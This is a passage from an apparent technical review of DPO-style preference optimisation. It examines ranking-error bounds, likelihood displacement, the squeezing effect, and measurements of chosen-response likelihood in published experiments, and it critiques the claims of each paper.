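Most of the results above assume that a model can give any response any score. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) restrict the scores and ask whether a model with nearly the lowest loss in its class also ranks pairs correctly. They call a class equicontinuous if, for any $\varepsilon>0$, some prompt has two responses whose scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every model in the class. They have near-synonyms in mind. This condition is weaker than the usual definition of equicontinuity.

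The proof needs only one such pair. Suppose all annotators prefer the first of two near-synonyms and no model in the class can produce a score gap above $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The best model has a DPO loss of 0.688, and a model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher. If a tie counts as a mistake, the ranking error is 0 for the best model and 1 for the other. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the difference in loss approaches 0 while the difference in ranking error stays at 1. So no useful bound on ranking error in terms of excess loss holds for every distribution of pairs. The same reasoning applies to the hinge loss and other standard losses.

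This does not conflict with properness, which compares a probability forecast with every possible alternative. In the example the honest forecast is 1, which no model in the class can express. The best available forecast is 0.5025, and log loss correctly scores 0.5 as almost equally good, but ranking error jumps between the two. The theorem is also consistent with the accuracy bound from Wills and colleagues, which measures excess loss relative to the best possible forecast, including those outside the class. Both models have an excess loss of about 0.69 by that measure, far too large for the bound to guarantee anything about their accuracy.

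The theorem is narrower than Mohri and Zhong's summary of it, which warns that a loss driven to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. A misranked or tied pair has a DPO loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.01 leaves at most 1.4% of pairs misranked in any model class. A loss close to the best in the class can be misleading when that best loss is high. The theorem also requires limits on the scores. If a model can rank a pair correctly and its scores can be scaled up freely, the gap between the pair's scores can be made arbitrarily large. Mohri and Zhong use this fact to show that DPO ranks correctly on finite, noise-free data.

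Their remedy is a target margin. If every model in the class separated every pair by at least $\gamma$, a small excess loss would guarantee a small excess ranking error. But a continuous model that prefers A for one prompt and B for another must pass through a tie somewhere in between, so they put the margin in the loss, as SimPO does. For log loss $f$ with a target margin $\gamma$, the guarantee becomes

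$$\text{ranking error}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(g-\gamma)\big]}{f(-\gamma)}.$$

This inequality also holds at $\gamma=0$, which weakens the claim that a margin is necessary. A margin can even loosen the bound. If the model ranks every pair correctly with a gap of 2, the bound on ranking error is 18% without a margin and 24% with $\gamma=1$. For the near-synonyms that motivated the margin, the bound stays close to 100% whatever the value of $\gamma$, because the model still cannot separate them.

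The practical proposal, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), makes the target margin proportional to the distance between the two responses, for instance in an embedding space. Near-synonyms get almost no margin, and clearly different responses get a large one. When annotators must choose one response, each pair then needs a link function that matches its own margin, so the same gap implies different preference probabilities for different pairs.

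Mohri and Zhong trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SA-DPO and with standard DPO, then compared the two models' responses to conversational prompts. PairRM, an automatic judge, rated the SA-DPO response higher in 58.5% of comparisons. On held-out pairs with clearly different responses, SA-DPO ranked 79.8% correctly, against 77.4% for DPO and 78.7% for SimPO. On pairs with more similar responses, the figures were 74.6% for SA-DPO, 72.7% for DPO and 73.3% for SimPO.

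These gains are modest. A smaller target margin for near-synonyms cannot explain the advantage over DPO, which has no target margin. In a test on 100 near-identical pairs, SA-DPO ended with much larger gaps than DPO, about 6.3 against 1.7. The smaller margin is a more plausible explanation in the comparison with SimPO, which uses the same margin for every pair.

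## Small experiments on where the lost probability goes

A preference loss can improve while both responses in a pair become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Other responses must then gain probability, and small experiments can show which ones do.

### One gradient step on a softmax

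Suppose every response is a single token with its own logit $z_i$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A gradient step of size $s$ that raises the chosen token's log-probability adds $s(1-p_w)$ to its logit and subtracts $s\,p_j$ from the logit of every other token $j$. A step that lowers the rejected token's log-probability subtracts $s(1-p_l)$ from its logit and adds $s\,p_j$ to every other logit. DPO takes both steps at once with the same $s$, so the $s\,p_j$ terms cancel. The chosen token's logit rises by $s$, the rejected token's falls by $s$, and the other logits don't change.

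The table shows the effect of a single large step, with $s=1$.

| | Most likely token | Chosen token | Another token | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Push the rejected token down only | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Push the chosen token up only | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Both, as in DPO | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Pushing down the rejected token without pushing up the chosen token makes the chosen token less likely. The rejected token's probability falls by only 0.04, but the most likely token's probability rises by 0.12, because its logit rises by 0.70 while the chosen token's rises by only 0.15. Pushing up the chosen token as well reverses the fall in its probability.

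Under the full DPO step, tokens that appear in no pair keep their logits, so their probabilities change only through the softmax's normalisation, all by the same factor. As in Ma and colleagues' update formula, a small step raises these probabilities if the rejected token is more likely than the chosen one. The chosen token's probability never falls, so likelihood displacement requires parameters that several responses share.

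With shared parameters, a small step changes the log-probability of any response $y$ by approximately

$$s\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\cdot\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big),$$

where the gradients are taken with respect to the parameters. The chosen response falls when $\nabla\log\pi(y_w)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_l)$ exceeds $\|\nabla\log\pi(y_w)\|^2$. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive this condition and attribute the fall to similarity between the two responses. Similarity is not sufficient, however. The condition can hold only if the rejected response also has the larger gradient. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the chosen responses' log-probability first rose and then fell, and the difference between the two sides of the condition changed sign accordingly.

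### Training on one prompt and one pair of tokens

Earlier work attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or the SFT phase. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with single-token responses. The prompts they used asked whether the model would say a given statement. After a short round of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one of them, with a preference such as "Yes" over "No". They repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

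The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over runs, and the notable tokens that gained probability. Tokenisers treat "yes", "Yes" and versions with a leading space as different tokens.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall | Gainers with a similar meaning | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" | none |
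| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variant of "no" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The size of the fall in the chosen response's probability does not distinguish the two. The largest fall, for "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, was benign. By step 100, two lower-case versions of "yes" had gained 0.69 and 0.26 in probability, so the model's answer still expressed agreement with the statement.

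The clearest harmful case was OLMo-1B. After five steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40. But by step 25, the probability of a lower-case "no" had risen by 0.90 and that of a capitalised "No" with a leading space by 0.09, leaving almost none for "Yes".

The table also measures falls between any two training steps, whereas Razin and colleagues' formal definition of displacement compares the start of training with the end. In four of the six rows (all but OLMo-1B's "No" and Llama-3-8B's "Yes"), the chosen token was on average more likely at step 100 than before DPO began. Gemma-2B's "No", for example, ended 0.84 higher. The experiment shows that a chosen token can lose much of its probability while the DPO loss keeps improving, but in most rows the drop was temporary or only partly undid an earlier gain.

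Skipping SFT did not prevent the falls, and neither did replacing DPO with IPO, although most of the falls were smaller with IPO. OLMo-1B's probability for "No" still dropped from 0.88 to 0.01 under IPO, and its probability for "Yes" had risen by 0.50 by step 25.

### How "No" over "Never" can favour "Yes"

A language model summarises the text so far as a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, the unembedding, and its logit is the inner product $W_z\cdot h$. Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which training can move all of these vectors freely. Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$. The log-probability of any other token $z$ then changes at a rate proportional to

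$$W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l),$$

plus a term that is the same for all of these tokens.

Suppose the unembeddings lie on a line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. The direction from "Never" to "No" is positive, so training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the positive direction. A small move $\varepsilon$ changes the three logits by $-2\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" rises relative to both. If the pair had been "Yes" over "No", the move would also have been positive, and it would have favoured "Yes" and its synonyms.

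Training also moves the unembeddings, which raises the chosen token's logit in proportion to $\|h\|^2$. The chosen token becomes less likely only when the movement of $h$ outweighs this increase. If $h$ is frozen, only the increase remains, and Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token then never becomes less likely.

They support the explanation by splitting $W_w-W_l$ into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for every model and pair in the table. This is weak evidence, because most directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The perpendicular part was also most dominant for Gemma-2B's "No" over "Never", which had the smallest fall in probability.

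When a model is trained on several prompts, the lost probability can also go to another prompt's chosen answer. This can happen when the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, and it can lower the probability of a prompt's own chosen answer even when the two preference pairs do not contradict each other.

### Predicting displacement for full responses

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every token position matter. Razin and colleagues turn their analysis into a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ for the same sum over the rejected response. The score is

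$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula has the same form as the exact gradient condition above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. To derive it, Razin and colleagues set many coefficients to one. This is a rough approximation, since on average over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked.

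"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tested the CHES score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, it ranked the preference pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always showed more displacement. Chosen responses lost the most log-probability in the highest-scoring group and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring one. Neither the edit distance between the responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the falls.

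CHES partly measures length. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a chosen response of $n$ tokens and a rejected response of $m$ tokens would score $n(m-n)$, which is positive exactly when the rejected response is longer. Real embeddings are less uniform, but more than 99% of their inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. High-scoring pairs also tended to have longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues did not test whether the difference in length alone would predict displacement as well as CHES does. They used a length-adjusted version of the score in their next experiment.

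### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and had each model generate two responses to every prompt. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

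DPO trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT to prefer one refusal to another, but it also made them more likely to comply, much as OLMo-1B had briefly moved from "No" to "Yes". After one epoch, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. These same-type pairs tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one response of each type.

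They then compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, or about 18 pairs. The second changed the loss by adding an SFT term for the chosen response. The third replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from other models. The table shows how much the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed on each training set.

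| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering and the SFT term both prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more, even though the chosen responses still became much less likely. Filtering appears to have worked by making the displacement benign. When the rejected response complies with the request and the chosen one refuses, training moves the model away from compliance in general, so probability lost by one refusal can go to other refusals. The SFT term instead protects the particular refusals in the data.

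The filtered run used 95% less data, and Razin and colleagues report no comparison with a random 5% of the pairs. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. Filtering gave similar results when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals dropped again when it kept more.

Refusals are a favourable case for filtering because there are many acceptable ways to refuse. A mathematics problem may have only a few correct solutions, so displacing probability from them is almost always harmful. Razin and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier reports that DPO worsens mathematical reasoning. They expect displacement to be benign in many cases of general instruction following, since DPO has often improved models there.

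### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to the downward push on rejected responses. They prove that in a softmax model with fixed features, this push always raises the probability of the most likely other token. It also tends to raise the probability of other tokens that are already likely and lower that of unlikely ones. They call this the squeezing effect.

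The effect is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely. In the second row of the softmax table, the rejected token started at 0.05, and the chosen token fell from 0.15 to 0.10. If the rejected token had started at 0.40 and the most likely of the others at 0.35, the same push would have raised the other three tokens, with the chosen one going from 0.15 to 0.17. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in vision-language models to rejected responses that the model can already tell apart easily. DPO reduces its weight on such pairs slowly. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose log-probability gap has widened by 20 nats still has about a quarter of its initial weight.

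Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. During DPO, nearly all of these became less likely. To find where the probability went, they fed the model the chosen response one token at a time and added up the log-probability of its top prediction at each position. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Longer SFT before DPO, which makes a model's predictions more concentrated, made the probabilities of the tracked responses fall faster, as the theory predicts.

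The rise from −113 to −63 shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but not that the tokens that were most likely before training gained probability. Ren and Sutherland picked the top prediction again at each measurement, so the top token could have changed during training. Each top prediction also follows the text of the chosen response, so together they might not form a response the model would generate.

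They tested their explanation more directly by making the rejected responses more likely before DPO. They trained one model with SFT on both chosen and rejected responses, and another on chosen responses only. ChatGPT, used as a judge, preferred the first model's responses in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. Claude preferred them in 60% after the same four epochs. The probabilities of the tracked responses also fell more slowly in the first model.

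Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found only part of this benefit in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.6 under standard DPO, but by 20.3 when extra SFT first raised the probability of the rejected responses. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by about 12 in both cases.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and suggests that the downward push may help DPO generalise better than SFT. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to prediction errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and argues that an optimiser designed to avoid sharp curvature weakens squeezing.

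### Where the predictions conflict

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot explain displacement in the setting of Ren and Sutherland's proof. With fixed features and single-token responses, the upward push on the chosen token cancels the harmful part of the downward push, as in the last row of the softmax table. Ren and Sutherland accept this when both pushes act on the same context, but reply that in longer responses the model predicts chosen and rejected tokens after different preceding text, so the pushes no longer cancel.

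The reply is right about the cancellation but doesn't explain how pushing down a rejected token affects predictions within the chosen response. If the contexts were entirely separate, it would have no effect. The effect carries over only if the two contexts have similar hidden embeddings, the kind of similarity CHES measures. For longer responses, squeezing therefore depends partly on the geometry that Razin and colleagues describe.

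The two accounts predict different results for single tokens, and the experiments support the geometric account. When Llama-3-8B's "Yes" reached a probability of 0.99, it was the most likely token, so squeezing would have raised it further. Instead, nearly all of that probability moved to other spellings of "yes".

The refusal experiment also fits poorly with the squeezing explanation. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that squeezing should be weaker when the model generates its own training responses, because the rejected ones are then fairly likely. Razin and colleagues used such responses and still found large falls in probability.

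The bag-of-words policy that Fisch and colleagues analysed suggests that lost probability can also go to strings that repeat a favoured word. In the earlier example, DPO ended up favouring "good good good" over the chosen "good clear answer". Under the general formula for a gradient step, a string gains probability if its count of "good" minus its count of "bad" is above the policy's average, and loses probability if it is below. The chosen response has a difference of 1, so it gains probability until the average reaches 1. At that point the two logits have each moved by about 0.69 and the chosen response has a probability of 0.022. From then on it loses probability to strings with more copies of "good". All strings start out equally likely, so initial probability cannot explain where the lost probability goes.

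Jian and colleagues' mass-shift theorem is consistent with squeezing instead. It states that if a DPO step lowers the chosen response's probability, the rejected response does not gain probability and the lost probability goes mainly to the most likely response. The gradient condition implies the first claim but not the second, because it contains no information about the gradient of the most likely response.

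The bag-of-words policy is a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose the word probabilities are 0.50 for "clear", 0.40 for "good", 0.08 for "answer" and 0.02 for "bad". The average difference between the counts of "good" and "bad" is 1.14, so a small DPO step lowers the probability of "good clear answer". It lowers the probability of the most likely string, "clear clear clear", even faster, and raises the probability of "good good good", which is only about half as likely as "clear clear clear". The theorem also fails when the chosen response is the most likely one, as "Yes" was in Llama-3-8B.

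According to a corollary in the same paper, the chosen response's probability always changes at least as favourably as the rejected one's. The Llama-3-8B result contradicts this as well, because the probability of "Yes", the chosen response, fell by 0.96, while that of "No" could have fallen by at most 0.01. A small step on a single pair guarantees a wider gap between the log-probabilities, but not between the probabilities.

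Jian and colleagues tested the theorem by asking a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 11 × 12. From 500 sampled responses, they chose five correct ones as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely response. DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. It also raised the probability of the omitted response, which shows that DPO can strengthen a response that appears in no pair. The test did not cover the disputed part of the theorem, because the preferred responses did not become less likely.

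None of these experiments shows which destination is most common in ordinary training. The theories describe single steps or very simple models, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not readily identify which full responses will gain. In their single-token experiments they could check every token, but trained on the same pair for 100 steps. With longer responses, researchers can follow only a tiny share of the probability. Even after DPO, the top predictions that Ren and Sutherland tracked had an average total log-probability of −63, or a probability of about $4\times10^{-28}$. For a typical prompt, nearly all the probability was on responses outside the tracked set both before and after training.

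## Likelihoods measured during full training runs

After a full training run, researchers can compute the exact probability of any given response but not of every possible response, so studies of these runs rely on a few partial measurements.

### What the measurements miss

The most common measurement is the average log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. Each response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a few tokens can account for most of a fall. If one token in a 200-token response drops from a probability of 0.5 to 0.00002, the response's log-probability falls by about 10 nats even if the other 199 tokens don't change.

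Some researchers also track the combined probability of the two responses in a pair, which is tiny for long texts. A 200-token response with an average loss of 1 nat per token has a probability of about $10^{-87}$. If the log-probability of both responses falls by 12 nats, less than $10^{-86}$ of probability moves to other responses, which cannot noticeably change what the model generates. The fall matters only if many similar responses also became less likely, and nobody tracked those.

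The average log-probability that the trained model assigns to its own sampled responses measures how concentrated the policy has become, but not whether it concentrates on good responses. Subtracting the average log-probability of the same responses under the reference model gives an estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, but a policy can move equally far towards better answers or towards gibberish.

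### Falls during training and on held-out pairs

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of DPO by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback (roughly 640 pairs). Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, and Cho and colleagues infer that probability moved to responses outside the data. This must be true, but for long responses the amount that left the pairs themselves is negligible. Their argument depends on similar responses also having lost probability, which they consider likely but did not measure.

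In their comparison with other losses, adding an SFT term to DPO pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 100%, but the model still ended almost as far from the reference as the DPO model, with a KL divergence of 347 against 372. When asked to solve $X^2+3=12$, the DPO model kept repeating the equation, and the model with the SFT term wrote a long string of meaningless fractions. This is one prompt after severe overtraining, but it shows that a model can assign high probability to the chosen responses in its training data and still generate nonsense.

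Cho and colleagues attribute the problem to the pressure to make rejected responses less likely. Their Bounded DPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities, so driving the current probability towards zero lowers the loss by only a limited amount. With this change, the chosen responses became more likely and the KL divergence was only 177, which supports their explanation.

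In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured likelihoods after more typical training. They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback and, separately, on Capybara, another preference dataset. DPO lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs too, so the fall is not limited to memorised examples.

They attribute displacement to similarity between the two responses, and cite an UltraFeedback pair in which both are "Female." That pair cannot cause displacement under DPO, because the gradients of identical responses cancel. Their gradient measurements are better evidence. In Llama 3-8B before DPO, the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses had a positive inner product for 71.4% of held-out pairs, though a positive inner product alone does not meet the gradient condition for displacement.

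DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's score by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the quantity inside the sigmoid becomes

$$s_w-f s_l=f(s_w-s_l)+(1-f)s_w.$$

This is a slightly smaller gap plus a bonus for making the chosen response more likely. With $f=0.95$, the perplexity of held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss differs by about 1.4 nats per token, or 290 nats over a 200-token response. The bonus would raise the likelihood of the chosen response whatever caused it to fall, so this result is a weak test of the similarity explanation.

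Setting $f=1.05$ turns the bonus into a penalty, so the loss improves if both responses become less likely by the same factor. In a run with this setting, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

### Why chosen responses can fall while outputs improve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives a reason to expect the average log-probability of chosen responses to fall even when training goes well. Suppose SFT has matched the distribution of chosen responses exactly. Log loss is strictly proper, so any other policy gives those responses a lower average log-probability. The fall equals the KL divergence from the reference policy to the new policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

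For example, suppose 70% of the chosen responses are A and the rest are B. If preference training raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.9, the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls by 0.154 nats, as in the rain example, even if A is the better response. The argument is weaker when SFT used different data. Yang and colleagues' Llama model was fine-tuned on UltraChat, a separate collection of conversations, so preference training could have raised its log-probabilities for UltraFeedback's chosen responses.

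Rafailov and colleagues studied how likelihood relates to quality by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 92,000 preference pairs, three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the larger models held up better.

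Win rates formed the same hump when plotted against the average fall in the log-probability of held-out chosen responses, with better summaries at moderate falls and worse ones at large falls. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that falling likelihoods are "even necessary for improvement" in the standard pipeline. The curves do not establish this because they show only that the falls and the improvement occurred together, and Bounded DPO shows that a different loss can raise chosen likelihoods.

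They also fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF,

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more clearly than this particular formula.

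For models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the pairwise forecasts had a clear relationship with win rate. A better score on the annotators' choices, even under a strictly proper rule, did not reliably indicate better summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues also built a toy problem small enough to track every possible response. A recurrent network chose one of three actions three times in a row, giving 27 possible sequences. They ran SFT on three of these sequences, then trained the network on a single preference between two of the three. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a large share of the probability could move to a few sequences that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the preference pair. As underdetermination predicts, the DPO results varied considerably between repetitions, and in some runs the chosen sequence kept much of its probability.

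### Different losses in the same set-up

In the summarisation runs, DPO and SLiC performed similarly, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$ and deteriorated less. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. If properness determined how likelihoods behave, DPO and IPO should instead have resembled each other more than either resembled SLiC, whose hinge loss cannot recover the preference probability.

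IPO's finite target is a more plausible explanation. With one label per pair and $\beta=0.1$, IPO's loss is lowest when the log-probability gap has widened by 10 nats. SLiC's loss also stops falling at 10 nats, but unlike IPO's, it does not rise if the gap widens further. This difference may be why SLiC behaved more like DPO.

Mouiche and Bahi found an even larger difference between DPO and IPO. They trained Pythia-410M for five epochs on 5,001 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows average changes in log-probability from the SFT model, in nats. Gate-DPO is their own method.

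| Training | Log-probability gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after extra SFT on both responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level version | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Three of these methods widened the gap by 8.5 to 8.9 nats, but the change in the chosen responses' log-likelihood ranged from a fall of 12.2 nats to a rise of 1.3. Trained language models can therefore have similar gaps but very different likelihoods, as in the four-response example. Properness does not explain the difference, since DPO and IPO are both strictly proper for the annotator's choice.

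The exact numbers should be read with some caution, because Mouiche and Bahi also report a fall of only 4.8 nats for chosen responses under DPO with the same model, number of pairs and number of epochs. They treat a smaller fall in the likelihood of unrelated text as healthier, but that category includes randomly shuffled words, to which a good model should assign low likelihood.

Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected response's score by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the response becomes less likely. Mouiche and Bahi tested it on four models, and it raised the probability of chosen responses for all of them on both Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They take this as support for the squeezing explanation, in which pushing down already unlikely responses makes the chosen responses less likely too. However, their multiplier averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.7, so, like DPO-Shift, it also directly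 rewarded raising the chosen response's probability. Training with a constant multiplier of the same average size would test whether targeting unlikely responses matters.

Under standard DPO on Anthropic-HH, the log-likelihood of chosen responses fell by 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. In LLaMA-7B, the log-likelihood of rejected responses also fell by only 0.9 nats, so the gap between chosen and rejected responses hardly widened. That run is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn preferences without displacement.

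### Falls concentrated in a few tokens

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured how the log-probability of each token changed when Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT were trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. In the Llama model, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10 nats.

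In the other two models, tokens that lost more than 2 nats under DPO made up 4.9% of tokens for Mistral and 1.8% for OLMo, but their losses equalled about 68% of the net fall in both cases. Their share of all losses was smaller, because gains on other tokens made the net fall smaller than the sum of the losses.

Many of these outliers were full stops, commas, line breaks and common words such as "the". If a full stop becomes unlikely, the model may just be more likely to continue the sentence, which can improve or worsen the text. Im and colleagues argue that this concentration explains how DPO can improve generated text while making chosen responses less likely. That is plausible, but the number of affected tokens does not show how much they affect the output, since a change in the first few words of a refusal can decide whether the model complies with a request.

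To test their account, they normalised DPO's scores by length and added a penalty for changes in the two responses' total length-normalised probability. In the Llama model, this kept the chosen responses' likelihood roughly steady, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.7% under DPO to 25.0%. In the other two models, the win rate improved even though the chosen responses' likelihood fell further than under DPO. The average fall per token was 0.48 nats rather than 0.30 for Mistral, and 0.38 rather than 0.16 for OLMo. The methods used different learning rates and values of $\beta$, so this is not a controlled comparison, but smaller average falls cannot explain the improvement in those two models.

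### Whether larger falls predict worse responses

If falling likelihood were the main problem, losses that keep chosen responses likely should produce better text. Im and colleagues tested two such losses: DPO with an SFT term and DPOP, which penalises any fall in the chosen response's likelihood below its reference value. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with SFT term | DPOP |
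|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 4.1% | 15.9% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 4.4% |

DPO did best of the three in every model. But it lowered the average score on seven reasoning and common-sense benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.3 points, while DPOP raised it by 0.8 to 1.4. Protecting the chosen responses may therefore help preserve other abilities even when it does not improve win rates.

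Cho and colleagues found a different ranking on IFEval, a 541-prompt test of instruction following. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the full UltraFeedback dataset, DPO scored 25.3, DPO with an SFT term 26.0, DPOP 26.5 and Bounded DPO 27.2. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Bounded DPO again scored highest, at 74.3 against 72.7 for DPO, but DPOP scored slightly below DPO. Each score comes from a single run at the best of several settings, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

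Lowering $f$ in DPO-Shift makes the chosen responses more likely, which allows a more gradual comparison. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational questions that GPT-4o scored out of ten, Llama 3-8B scored 5.64 after SFT and 6.51 after DPO. Its scores with DPO-Shift did not change steadily as $f$ fell. They were 6.44 at $f=0.95$, 6.74 at $f=0.9$ and 6.12 at $f=0.5$, the setting that favours the chosen responses most. Of the 16 settings tested, which included fixed and changing values of $f$, 7 beat DPO for Llama and 3 did for Qwen.

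Yang and colleagues report clearer gains when an AI judge compares the two methods' answers. But they gave the judge the dataset's reference answer and told it to consider how closely each method's answer matched it, which favours a method that makes the chosen responses more likely. Mouiche and Bahi's judges also considered similarity to a reference answer. They preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but each test used only 30 prompts, and some of the responses repeated one word dozens of times.

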